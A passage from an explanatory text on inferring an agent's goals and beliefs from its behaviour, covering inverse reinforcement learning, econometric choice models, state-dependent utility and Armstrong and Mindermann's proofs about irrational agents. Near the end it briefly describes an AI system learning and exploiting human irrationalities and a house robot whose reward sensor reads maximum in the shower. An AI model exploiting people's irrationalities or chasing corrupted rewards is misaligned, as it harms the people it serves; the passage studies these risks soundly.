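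An experimenter who can set the transition probabilities at will can provably recover the reward of every state, up to a scale factor and an additive constant, and the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required. A simple design shows why a few can be enough. Suppose the experimenter already knows the best and worst states and assigns them rewards of 1 and 0. In any other state, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble that puts it permanently in the best state with probability p and in the worst with probability 1 − p. It stays if the state is worth more than p. The experimenter sees the agent's whole policy, so one environment tests every state at once. Each new environment, with p adjusted separately for each state, halves the interval in which each reward could lie. Ten environments therefore locate every reward to within a thousandth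 of the range.

The agent has to know the odds of each gamble and want something. No series of experiments can rule out the zero reward, because an agent that cares about nothing might happen to act like one that cares about cheese. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to succeed only when the agent isn't indifferent. Few experimenters can build arbitrary environments, so Amin and Singh also consider a fixed set of them. Choosing the most informative environment from that set at each step is close to the best strategy.

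*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that two environments can be enough, but it assumes an agent that gets a bonus for varying its actions. This agent is noisily rational: it chooses better actions more often, but doesn't always choose the best. Its choices therefore reveal more than those of a perfect optimiser, which show only which action is best. The agent chooses one action e ≈ 2.7 times as often as another when the first action's value is higher by λ, the weight on the bonus, so an observer can calculate differences in value from how often it chooses each action. To do this, the observer must know λ and the exact form of the noise.

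Even then, one environment is not enough. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with a policy π are those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states),

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward function, and v is then what the states are worth to the agent. This is potential shaping again, with Φ = −v. A count of the unknowns gives the same answer. In a problem with 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find, but the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers and leaves 10 free, one for each state.

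A second policy can determine those 10 numbers, except for an overall constant, if it comes from an agent with the same reward and either a different discount factor or a sufficiently different environment. For example, the student's choices at γ = 0.9 mix what she enjoys now with what she expects later, and a second discount factor changes the mixture. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for "sufficiently different", based on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. If only the discount factor differs, the actions must lead to sufficiently different places. If every action led to the same place, for instance, patient and impatient agents would behave identically.

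Observing an agent in a single environment can be enough to infer its rewards if it faces a known deadline and those rewards do not change as the deadline approaches. On the last step, the agent has no later steps to plan for, so its choice depends on the immediate reward and any known final payoff. Its earlier choices add information about future rewards. Cao and colleagues, who extend a 2021 result by Kim and others, require that the agent can reach every state and that its actions lead to sufficiently varied histories.

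These results have practical limits. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing more agents can't fully identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of what the agents do. An ice-cream seller may love sunshine or merely tolerate it, but she can't affect the weather, so her feelings about it never affect her decisions. The two-environment results also assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If it may also depend on the next state, the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell applies, and changing the environment while keeping the discount factor the same can't distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it. And if two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

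As with the commuter, knowing the goal matters most when the observer wants to predict behaviour under changed conditions. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will give misleading predictions. Even then, the observer doesn't always need to know the whole goal. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward that fits the behaviour of two observed agents also yields the best policy in a third environment, even if the observer can't tell which reward is the true one. Similarly, an observer can predict where the ice-cream seller will park her van without knowing how much she likes the sun.

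### What econometricians have to fix in advance

Econometricians reached similar conclusions earlier, using data on careers, schooling and retirement. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person repeatedly picks one of several alternatives, taking the future into account. The researcher sees the person's circumstances and choices, but not the preference shocks, which are temporary influences on taste that make similar people choose differently.

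Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, work out exactly what the researcher must settle before such data determine a utility function:

- the probability distribution of the preference shocks;
- the discount factor, β;
- the present and future utility of one alternative, the reference.

Once the researcher fixes these, only one set of utilities for the other alternatives fits the choices. If the researcher fixes them differently, another set fits equally well.

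Suppose 73% of workers aged 64 stay in work for another year and the rest retire. If the shocks follow the usual logistic form, the total value of working exceeds that of retiring by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit. Suppose also that working another year improves a worker's prospects next year by 2 units, through a larger pension. This year's work itself is then worth 1 − 2β units more to her than retirement, where β is the weight she gives to next year. If she ignores the future (β = 0), she prefers the work itself to retirement by 1 unit. If β = 0.9, she prefers retirement by 0.8 units and stays in work for the pension. Both values of β fit the same data, so whether she seems to like working depends on the β that the researcher assumes.

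Fixing the utility of the reference alternative is harmless in a one-off choice, where only differences in utility matter, but it can distort the estimates when choices affect the future. If the researcher sets the utility of retirement to zero for everyone, when it is much lower for people in poor health, the error carries over into the estimated utility of working, because the value of working now includes the value of retiring in a later period. The freedom to set the reference utility is the same as the freedom to choose v in Cao and colleagues' formula, which has one arbitrary number for each state. They note that Magnac and Thesmar had a similar result for a different kind of randomness. If the researcher fixes only the shocks and the discount factor, the data still determine one comparison, between taking an alternative now and the reference next period and taking the reference both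 times, with the best available choices after that.

Researchers can do better if they know of something that affects a person's prospects but not this comparison. For example, two groups of workers might be alike in this comparison but face different pension rules some years later. Any difference in their behaviour now shows how much weight they give to the future, so β can be calculated. Magnac and Thesmar call this an exclusion restriction. Like the profit motive that economists attribute to firms, it comes from knowledge of the case, and researchers can't confirm it from the choices alone. Magnac and Thesmar also find that some common modelling assumptions, such as a final date or a choice that can't be reversed, aren't enough on their own to identify the utilities. Cao and colleagues later showed that a final date can be enough if rewards also stay the same over time and the available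 actions are varied enough.

Lasting differences between people make their goals even harder to infer. If the 64-year-olds are a mixture of two types whom the researcher can't tell apart, the 73% might come from equal numbers of each type, with rates of 90% and 56%, or from many other combinations. Magnac and Thesmar show that one type's behaviour could then be almost anything within the limits set by the totals, unless the researcher makes further assumptions about how the types differ.

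For all of their results, Magnac and Thesmar assume that people's expectations match the true probabilities, which they call quite a strong assumption. If the workers who stay on expect a larger pension increase than the rules provide, the researcher will mistake that expectation for a liking for work.

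## Telling what an agent wants from what it believes

Even when people are perfectly rational, different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour. For example, the workers' expectations about their pensions could explain their behaviour as well as a liking for work could.

A hand of poker shows how much the explanations can differ. Alice holds four tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two cards that would complete a straight flush. He has raised, and she can only call or fold. Most players want the money, but Alice may be attracted to Bob and hope that winning will make him more receptive to her later in the evening.

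| | Alice wants the money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks she has the better hand | Call | Fold |
| She thinks Bob has the better hand | Fold | Call |

If she calls, an observer can rule out two of the four combinations, but still can't tell whether she wants to win or expects to win. Her earlier play may not help, because she could have tried hard to win money all evening thinking Bob would enjoy beating a strong opponent. Asking her may not help either, since people have reasons to lie about both poker and attraction. If she could also raise, the observer would have more evidence, but would also have to consider more theories about how she expects Bob to respond.

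### Products of probability and utility

A single call is very little evidence. However, an observer who knew every bet a person would accept could still fail to separate her beliefs from her goals. Take a woman who can bet on tomorrow's weather and who thinks it will rain with probability p. Her expected utility from an option is

p · u(rain) + (1 − p) · u(dry),

where u(rain) is the utility of what she gets if it rains, and u(dry) of what she gets if it doesn't. Each probability appears only as a multiplier of a utility, so we can raise one and lower the other without changing the total:

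0.5 · u(rain) + 0.5 · u(dry) = 0.8 · [0.625 · u(rain)] + 0.2 · [2.5 · u(dry)].

Suppose an agent is offered a bet that wins her £x if it rains and loses her £y if it stays dry. If she thinks rain has a 50% chance and values a pound equally in all weathers, she accepts when x is greater than y. She makes the same choices if she thinks rain has an 80% chance but values a pound four times as much on a dry day, when she could spend it at the seaside. An observer therefore can't work out which description is right from any bets she makes on the weather.

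The same adjustment works for any number of states. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the general rule, which is to multiply the probability of each state s by any positive number γ(s), divide the state's utility by γ(s), and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one. In the weather example, γ is 1.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry. If the woman cares about money in both states, every probability of rain between 0 and 1 fits her bets equally well.

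A weather forecast might not help the observer tell the two descriptions apart. If the observer assumes the forecast is equally reliable under both, Bayes' rule multiplies the corresponding products of probability and value by the same factors, so the predicted bets still agree. Telling the woman the actual odds does help, provided she believes them. If the chance of rain is exactly 50%, she will still bet whenever x is greater than y if she values pounds equally in both kinds of weather, but only when x is greater than 4y if she values pounds more on dry days.

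### Savage's assumption and where it fails

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known theory that derives a single probability from choices. He set out axioms for preferences among acts, where an act specifies what the chooser gets in each state of the world. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, she chooses as if she maximised expected utility with one utility function and one set of probabilities.

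Karni points out that the probabilities are unique only if we also assume that a given outcome has the same utility in every state. If £10 is worth as much in the rain as in the sun, the weather bettor must think rain has a 50% chance. But the axioms don't imply this assumption, and no choice among acts can test it.

The premise is plausible for a bet between strangers on a horse race. It is much less plausible for insurance involving things that money can't replace, such as life, health and heirlooms, which Karni and Schmeidler (1980) had in mind in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*. Economists call a person's utility state-dependent if the value she puts on an outcome varies with the state in which she gets it.

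The economist Robert Aumann raised the difficulty in correspondence with Savage, using the case of a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works through four ways this man, Mr Smith, might react to her death. In each case, $x is worth x to him if she lives. He thinks she has a 50% chance of dying, except in the ascetic case, where he puts it at one in three.

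| If she dies, Mr Smith will be | Utility of $x if she dies | What his bets suggest to an observer using Savage's method |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | Contradictory odds, depending on the stakes |
| Ascetic | −x | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | Her death is impossible |
| Downhearted | x/2 | Her death has a one-in-three chance |

The cautious husband's contradiction appears when he compares a bet on his wife's death with a bet on an event that he thinks has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, he prefers the bet on the 10% event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9, he prefers the bet on her death, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The observer can't tell from these bets which event he considers more likely.

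The cautious and ascetic husbands both violate Savage's axioms, so the observer can see that something is wrong. But the devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of the axioms, and an observer who relies on the method will reach a definite but wrong conclusion about their beliefs.

Some theorists reply that this doesn't matter, because any combination of probability and utility that fits a person's choices among acts will also predict her other choices among them. That is true of the weather bettor. But Baccelli's Mr Smith may be a surgeon, and his wife may want to know what he really thinks of her chances. People also often hold that a medical decision should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities, which requires separating probabilities from utilities. Karni adds that separating them wrongly can cause wrong predictions when an insured person's own efforts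 affect the risk. When new information arrives, the insurer may offer her a policy that she will accept but that no longer gives her a reason to take the care the insurer is counting on.

Savage himself acknowledged that the problem was serious, but said that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Changing the odds

The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze proposed separating people's probabilities from their utilities by observing what they do when the probabilities change. This can happen because they act to influence events or because they learn something.

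His example is a sailor planning to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm builds. He may avoid the storm, or meet it and either suffer minor damage or lose his mast. Taking on a volunteer crew wouldn't affect the storm's path, but would make it less likely that a storm breaks the mast. Suppose the chances of minor damage and of losing the mast are 20% each if he sails alone, and 30% and 10% with a crew. An observer offers to replace one of the sailor's bets with another. The exchange would raise the sailor's utility by g if he suffers minor damage and by h if he loses the mast, and leave it unchanged if he meets no storm. It therefore raises his expected utility by 0.2g + 0.2h if he sails alone and by 0.3g + 0.1h with a crew, and these amounts are equal only if g = h.

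The observer can use this without knowing the percentages, provided they know that the crew shifts probability from dismasting to minor damage and can find an exchange that the sailor values equally with and without a crew. The sums of money in that exchange must then be worth the same to the sailor in both states. A weather report whose possible results have known probabilities allows a similar comparison between storm and no storm. Once the observer knows what money is worth to the sailor in each state relative to the others, the sailor's bets reveal his probabilities.

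This requires enough independent changes in the odds to cover all the states, and the crew must not alter what money is worth to the sailor in any of them. Drèze concedes that the full conditions are unlikely to hold in most situations. Karni's version also uses actions and new information, but relies on bets whose payouts leave the person equally well off in every state. Drèze notes that such bets are hard to imagine for life insurance or dangerous jobs, where perhaps no sum could compensate, so he works with equal gains in utility instead.

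Karni and Schmeidler had earlier proposed asking about hypothetical options whose descriptions include the odds. Suppose a football fan has to choose between going to the stadium and watching on television. Before he hears the forecast, the researcher asks which he would prefer if the chance of rain were 15%. His own beliefs about the weather don't affect his answer, so a full set of such answers reveals his utilities. The researcher can then compare these utilities with his actual choices to find his probabilities.

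A full set of answers, however, has to include comparisons between sitting in the stadium in the rain and sitting at home in the sunshine, and nobody can actually make that choice because nobody can choose the weather. Karni and Schmeidler think people can still make such comparisons, and point out that a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land is choosing between different chances of dying. Baccelli accepts the method but thinks any complete solution to state-dependent utility needs preferences that go beyond choices, which revealed preference doesn't officially allow. Even these comparisons wouldn't reveal the devastated husband's exact beliefs. His answers would show only that he is indifferent to money if his wife dies, and so that his refusal to bet on her death doesn't mean he thinks it impossible.

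### How finely to describe the options

Savage's other answer to the case of Mr Smith was to describe the outcomes more fully. "$50 and his wife is alive" and "$50 and his wife has died" are then different outcomes, and Mr Smith may value them differently without violating any axiom. Baccelli objects that the theory would then need Mr Smith's preferences over impossible options, such as one that gives him "$50 and his wife is alive" even if she dies. It would also rule out state-dependent utility by definition, even though economists who study insurance have good reason to think it exists.

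A similar problem arises even without uncertainty about states. The economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who would take an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the last one out of politeness. An observer who records the options as "apple" and "nothing" will conclude that she prefers each to the other. In another of Sen's examples, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but goes home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Her taste for tea is the same, but the longer menu has changed what she believes about her host.

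Both choices make sense if we redescribe the options as "the last apple" and "tea with someone who keeps cocaine". The philosopher John Broome showed that this remedy needs limits. His character Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains, because climbing frightens him, and home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers the mountains to home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences look like a cycle, but the cycle disappears if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. We could remove any cycle this way by including the rejected alternatives in the description of each option.

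Broome's solution is to distinguish between two outcomes only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice would probably qualify as such a difference, while the colour of the travel agent's tie would not. This is a normative assumption, because an observer has to decide which differences it is reasonable to care about before the choices can count as evidence.

### When only the beliefs are unknown

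Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer who already knows an AI agent's goal could predict what it will do in a new environment. They assume that the observer can see the agent's utility, Y, a number between 0 and 1, and that the agent always takes the decision it expects to give the highest Y. The observer is therefore uncertain about the agent's decision only because its beliefs are unknown.

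Bellot and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model, a set of equations that give the value of each variable in terms of other variables and hidden random factors. The model implies what would happen if somebody intervened to set a variable to a particular value. The agent is "grounded" in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities there for everything that could follow each of its decisions. Assuming that an agent is grounded is generous, since this is roughly what we might hope for after thorough training. The observer has the same information, including the results of decisions that the agent doesn't normally take.

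Somebody intervenes to fix some variables, Z, at the value z. The preference gap between decisions d and d* is the expected utility of d minus that of d*, according to the agent's own model. The observer can rule out d* if some decision d has a positive gap over it under every model that fits the data. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one.

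Their first theorem states exactly when an observer can rule out d* in a context c, meaning the information the agent has when it decides. For each decision, let m be the probability that the context is c and Z already equals z, y the average utility in such cases, and n the probability that Z has some other value. There must be some other decision d for which

y_d · m_d / (m_d + n_d)

is greater than

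(y_d* · m_d* + n_d*) / (m_d* + n_d*).

The observer can calculate all of these from the data. If the agent has no special information about the case, m and n add up to 1 and the condition simplifies to

y_d · m_d > y_d* · m_d* + n_d*.

The left-hand side is the worst case for d. It counts the results from cases in which Z already had the value z, and gives every other case a utility of 0. The right-hand side is the best case for d*, and gives every other case a utility of 1. If the left-hand side is still larger, d* cannot be the better choice under any model that fits the data. For example, suppose Z equalled z in 90% of past cases, and in those cases d always succeeded and d* always failed. The left-hand side is then 0.9 and the right-hand side is 0.1, so the observer can rule out d*.

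In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Z is 1 for 40% of patients and 0 for the rest, and Y is 1 if the treatment succeeds. The system is about to advise patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everybody. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on all the existing data but disagree about these patients:

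| Success rate | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All existing patients | 40% | 60% |
| Existing patients with Z = 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Everybody on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Everybody on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models disagree about how well the treatments would work if a drug changed Z to 1 in the 60% of patients whose Z was 0, which nobody has observed. In the first model, treatment 1 would cure two-thirds of these patients and treatment 0 none. In the second, treatment 0 would cure all of them and treatment 1 none. The system prescribes treatment 1 to existing patients with either model, so its behaviour doesn't show what it will prescribe to the new patients.

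The theorem gives the lower limit of each preference gap. In the worst case for treatment 1, it cures only the 40% of patients known to benefit, while treatment 0 cures its known 20% and all of the uncertain 60%, so the gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, it cures only its known 20% while treatment 1 cures everyone, so the gap is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both limits are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The data still narrow the range, because without them each gap could be as low as −1.

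These limits get wider as the assumptions become more realistic. If the system's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance, the worst cases fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the observer knows only that the environment has changed in some way that affects Z, both fall to −1, and no data from the old environment can rule out any decision. The limits also depend on knowing the system's goal. If the system pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured outcome in at least 90% of successful cases, the worst cases are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer doesn't know how that notion relates to the measured outcome, the behaviour puts no limit on the gap.

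The range narrows if we observe an agent that is grounded in several environments, or if we know which variables share hidden causes. But behaviour does not reveal every belief. One common definition calls a decision fair if the person affected would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with an agent that believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

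These are worst-case limits, and they give a contrived causal model as much weight as a natural one. A doctor who saw that treatment 1 cured every patient with Z = 1 would probably bet that the system would prescribe it to the new patients. But to justify that bet, she would need some reason to think the system's model resembles her own.

### Asking for beliefs

If the agent is a person, an observer can ask what she believes. The American economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that economists should ask people for their expectations as probabilities and combine the answers with data on their choices, instead of assuming what they believe. The commuter's trips on the long road by the lake showed only that v + 25q > 10, where v is the value of the view to her in minutes and q is her probability that the short road is blocked. If she says that q is 0.3, the view must be worth more than 2.5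 minutes to her, and if she says that it is 0, more than ten.

Asking an agent what she believes works only if she answers carefully and honestly. Researchers often pay people for accurate answers, but this turns the question into a bet, which brings back the problem of state-dependent utility. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman who believes her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If it would be worth twice as much, she will bet as though his chance were 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. Similarly, if supporters of two parties each bet on their own candidate, they may be overconfident, or they may value money differently depending on who wins.

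Tsakas's solution is to ask the wife to bet instead on which treatment her husband received. He joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a placebo, and she knows this but not which he gets. If the drug has no side effects, then once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care whether he got the drug or the placebo. She makes one bet for the case where he recovers and another for the case where he doesn't, and these bets should therefore reveal her true beliefs about which he got.

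Say they show that she would give the placebo a probability of 25% if he recovered and 56.25% if he didn't. These have to average out to the 50% that she was told, so if R is her overall probability of recovery in the trial,

0.25R + 0.5625(1 − R) = 0.5,

which gives R = 0.2. By Bayes' rule, her probability that he recovers if he gets the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2/0.5 = 10%. A placebo does nothing, so this is also what she believed before the trial.

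A real trial is seldom available, but a prediction by a doctor who has a 50% chance of being a charlatan would serve the same purpose. The method still assumes that she doesn't care about the trial or the doctor once she knows how her husband is, and the bets can't test this. But the researcher can choose a trial or doctor that makes this assumption more plausible, and can't make her indifferent to whether her husband recovers. The calculation also assumes that she revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule. If she doesn't, the researcher needs separate data on how she handles evidence to correct her answers.

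## Why goals cannot be inferred when the agent's rationality is unknown

So far, we have inferred goals and beliefs from behaviour by assuming that the agent reasons well. Real agents make mistakes, and an observer who ignores them can infer absurd goals. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on when behaviour counts as pursuing a goal, gives the example of a wasp caught in a sugar-water trap. If the observer assumes that the wasp is good at getting what it wants, its behaviour fits a desire to be in the trap better than a desire for sugar. Under the same assumption, a weak chess player who loses most of her games seems to be trying to lose.

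An observer who allows for an agent's mistakes has to infer them along with its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both, however much of it the observer has seen.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person acting in a Markov decision process whose rules the observer knows. Her reward function R gives each action in each state a score between −1 and 1. A planner p is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It corresponds to D in b = D(U, P, F), but it also includes the person's beliefs, so it contains all her good reasoning, biases and misconceptions. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. To separate the problem of unknown rationality from a shortage of data, they assume the observer knows the whole policy.

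### Every reward fits some planner

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives meets this condition, which proves the theorem.

Many planners besides this one would turn any given reward function into the commuter's policy. Suppose she drives to work on clear mornings and foggy ones, and the weather doesn't depend on what she does. With two kinds of morning and two roads, there are four possible policies. Hers is to take the long road by the lake when it is clear and the short road in fog. To keep the numbers finite, let the score for each combination of morning and road be −1, 0 or 1. There are then 3⁴ = 81 reward functions, and since a planner assigns one of the four policies to each of them, there are 4⁸¹ planners, or about 5.8 × 10⁴⁸. For any reward function,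 exactly a quarter of these planners produce her policy. An observer who thought all planners equally likely, whatever her reward, would therefore learn nothing about her reward from her policy.

To learn something, the observer has to regard some planners as more probable than others. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly point out that the probability of seeing π given R is undefined until the observer says how likely each planner is.

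The five pairs below all fit the commuter's policy. In the first, the long road takes 10 minutes longer, and the view is worth 12 minutes to her when she can see it and nothing in fog. The scores in that row are in units of 10 minutes.

| Explanation | Clear, long road | Clear, short road | Fog, long road | Fog, short road | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the view | 0.2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Takes the best road |
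| The negative of this | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the worst road |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows her policy whatever the scores |
| Greedy planner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the road with the higher immediate score |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the road with the lower immediate score |

The second row negates both the planner and the reward function in the first. For any planner p, the negative planner −p treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs in (−p, −R) therefore cancel, and the pair always produces the same policy as (p, R).

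Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. Anyone can construct them from a policy without understanding the agent. With the indifferent planner, she wants nothing and just carries out a routine. With the greedy planner, she wants only to do whatever she does. This is the construction that makes any behaviour maximise some utility function. With the anti-greedy planner, she wants only to avoid doing what she does, but she does it every morning anyway.

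### Predicting someone and helping her

All five explanations make the same prediction about which road she takes each morning. Experiments can't distinguish them either, because all five fit her whole policy, which includes what she would do if someone put up a sign at the junction or opened a gate. Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability disappears once the observer has seen an optimal agent in enough environments. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another kind, caused by unknown rationality, that can remain even after the observer has seen the agent in every environment.

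The explanations differ in what would help her. Suppose her employer offers her a chauffeur, who has to choose the road. If she likes the view and chooses well, he should take the same roads she does. If the negative explanation is right, he should do the reverse, taking the short road on clear mornings and the long road in fog. If she is indifferent, either road will do.

The same distinction separates a sales forecast from a judgement about consumers' welfare. A shopper might buy a drink only after seeing an advertisement for it. On one interpretation, she is rational, and her reward function gives the drink a high score once she has seen the advertisement. On another, the advertisement hasn't changed her reward function but has led her to make a purchase that scores badly. Sales are the same on both interpretations, so the manufacturer doesn't have to choose between them, but a regulator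 needs to choose in order to decide whether the advertisement is manipulative. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use the second interpretation to define "overriding" a person's reward function as putting her in a situation where her own policy serves that function badly.

A helper's good record of predicting people is therefore no evidence that it understands what they want. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI system trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. They add that knowing how people behave makes a system more powerful whether or not it shares people's aims, and that knowing people's irrationalities lets it exploit them.

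Real observers never know the whole policy, so prediction can still depend on why the agent acts as it does. Suppose the observer has seen the commuter only on clear mornings, when she always took the long road. If she likes the view and chooses well, she will take the short road in fog, but if she drives by habit, she will take the long one. The first foggy morning will distinguish these explanations, but to forecast her route before then, the observer has to assume something about her reasoning. The indifferent planner does not help, because it contains no information about foggy mornings until somebody adds it.

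An agent's goals are often the best basis for predicting what it will do in such unobserved situations, as in Dennett's example of the mouse and the food bar. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than the policy, and that it carries over better to new environments.

However, no new observation can distinguish a pair from its negative. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same action in every situation, including the foggy morning, so the observer can forecast every trip correctly and still infer the opposite of her actual goal.

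### What acting on the wrong goal can cost

Someone who acts on another person's behalf without knowing her reward function might hope to find a safe policy, one that does tolerably well whatever she wants. There is a limit to how safe it can be. The regret of a policy is the difference between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could have earned. If every reward function is possible, then for any policy π that the helper follows,

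max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

In words, the helper's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have.

The proof uses the reward function R with the largest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m. That gap, M − m, is the largest possible regret. If the helper's policy earns V under R, its regret is M − V. If the true reward function is −R instead, the same policy earns −V when the best possible total is −m, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half the largest possible regret.

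The chauffeur can achieve exactly this limit by tossing a coin. If he always takes the same road in given weather, that road might score −1 and the other 1, so he would lose 2 every morning, which is the maximum. If he tosses a coin, he scores 0 on average in that case and loses only 1. Letting her drive herself is no safer, because she may be wrong every time. In a similar case in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, an agent doesn't know which of two states it should be in. It can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value if it doesn't discount the future.

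The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that receive a distorted version of the true reward. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. Without some assumption about how readings relate to true rewards, the robot cannot tell whether the false reading is the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes, so it has no basis for choosing between them. Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as a similarly distorted signal of the person's reward. In the published reviews of their NeurIPS 2018 paper, one referee objected that this part added little to the earlier theorem and that the real novelty was the argument about simplicity.

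The bound is a weak guide to action. It describes the worst case but not how likely that case is, and it counts a reward function that nobody would take seriously, such as one that favours crashing the car, equally with any other. A chauffeur who can rule out such goals can do much better than toss a coin, but he needs some basis other than her policy for ruling them out.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

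Scientists often find that many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The indifferent planner and the greedy planner look contrived, so we might expect this principle to rule them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million sevens in a row have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A million digits chosen at random almost certainly have high complexity, because the program has to contain nearly all of them.

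The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching from one language to another changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but there is no limit on how large that amount can be. In one language, the single symbol "0" could stand for the sensible explanation of the commuter, while every other explanation takes billions of symbols. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can carry out a few basic operations in at most c extra bits, for some small number c. These operations include applying a planner to a reward function, putting a minus sign in front of both, and wrapping a policy in a planner that ignores its input. They need very little code in most ordinary languages. The greedy planner, for instance, takes a single loop that compares the scores of the available actions.

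To prove this, let (p, R) be the simplest pair compatible with the policy π, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. We can add a few instructions that apply p to R, which gives π, and then wrap π in the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. The new program is at most K + c bits long. No compatible pair has a program shorter than K bits, so the indifferent pair is within c bits of the minimum. The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Adding two minus signs to a program for a sensible pair (p, R) also gives a program for (−p, −R), and the same change converts it back, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c.

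How much this matters depends on the size of c. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the minus signs add three bits, the negative explanation is at least an eighth as probable as the sensible one, which is too probable for anyone planning to help the commuter to ignore. But if c is 20 bits, the proof is consistent with the sensible explanation being a million times more probable than its negative. The NeurIPS referee made a related complaint about the submitted draft, in which the corresponding constant had no upper limit.

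Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent planner does well, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring a simple reward function favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero everywhere, and requiring a simple planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would still allow a mixture, such as a planner that is indifferent on clear mornings and greedy in fog.

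Physicists mainly use Occam's razor to choose between theories that make different predictions about something they haven't yet observed, and a later experiment can show that they chose badly. An observer who already knows the commuter's whole policy cannot run such an experiment. The argument above therefore need not discredit Occam's razor in physics, even though a physicist could replace the laws of nature with one "law" that lists everything that ever happens.

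### Is the sensible explanation complex?

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation can be, but not that the sensible pair is more complex. If the sensible pair were the simplest of all, an observer who always chose the shortest program would find it. Armstrong and Mindermann informally conjecture that it is far from the simplest. A formal proof would need a definition of "sensible", which they take to mean "compatible with human judgements about rationality", and they note that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

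Their main argument is that a sensible pair must describe mistakes in great detail. In experiments by Ariely and others, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. A sensible pair for a shopper must specify how strongly anchoring affects her in every situation, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the degenerate pairs, this information is trivial, because the indifferent and greedy planners never make a mistake by their own standards and the anti-greedy planner makes the same one at every step.

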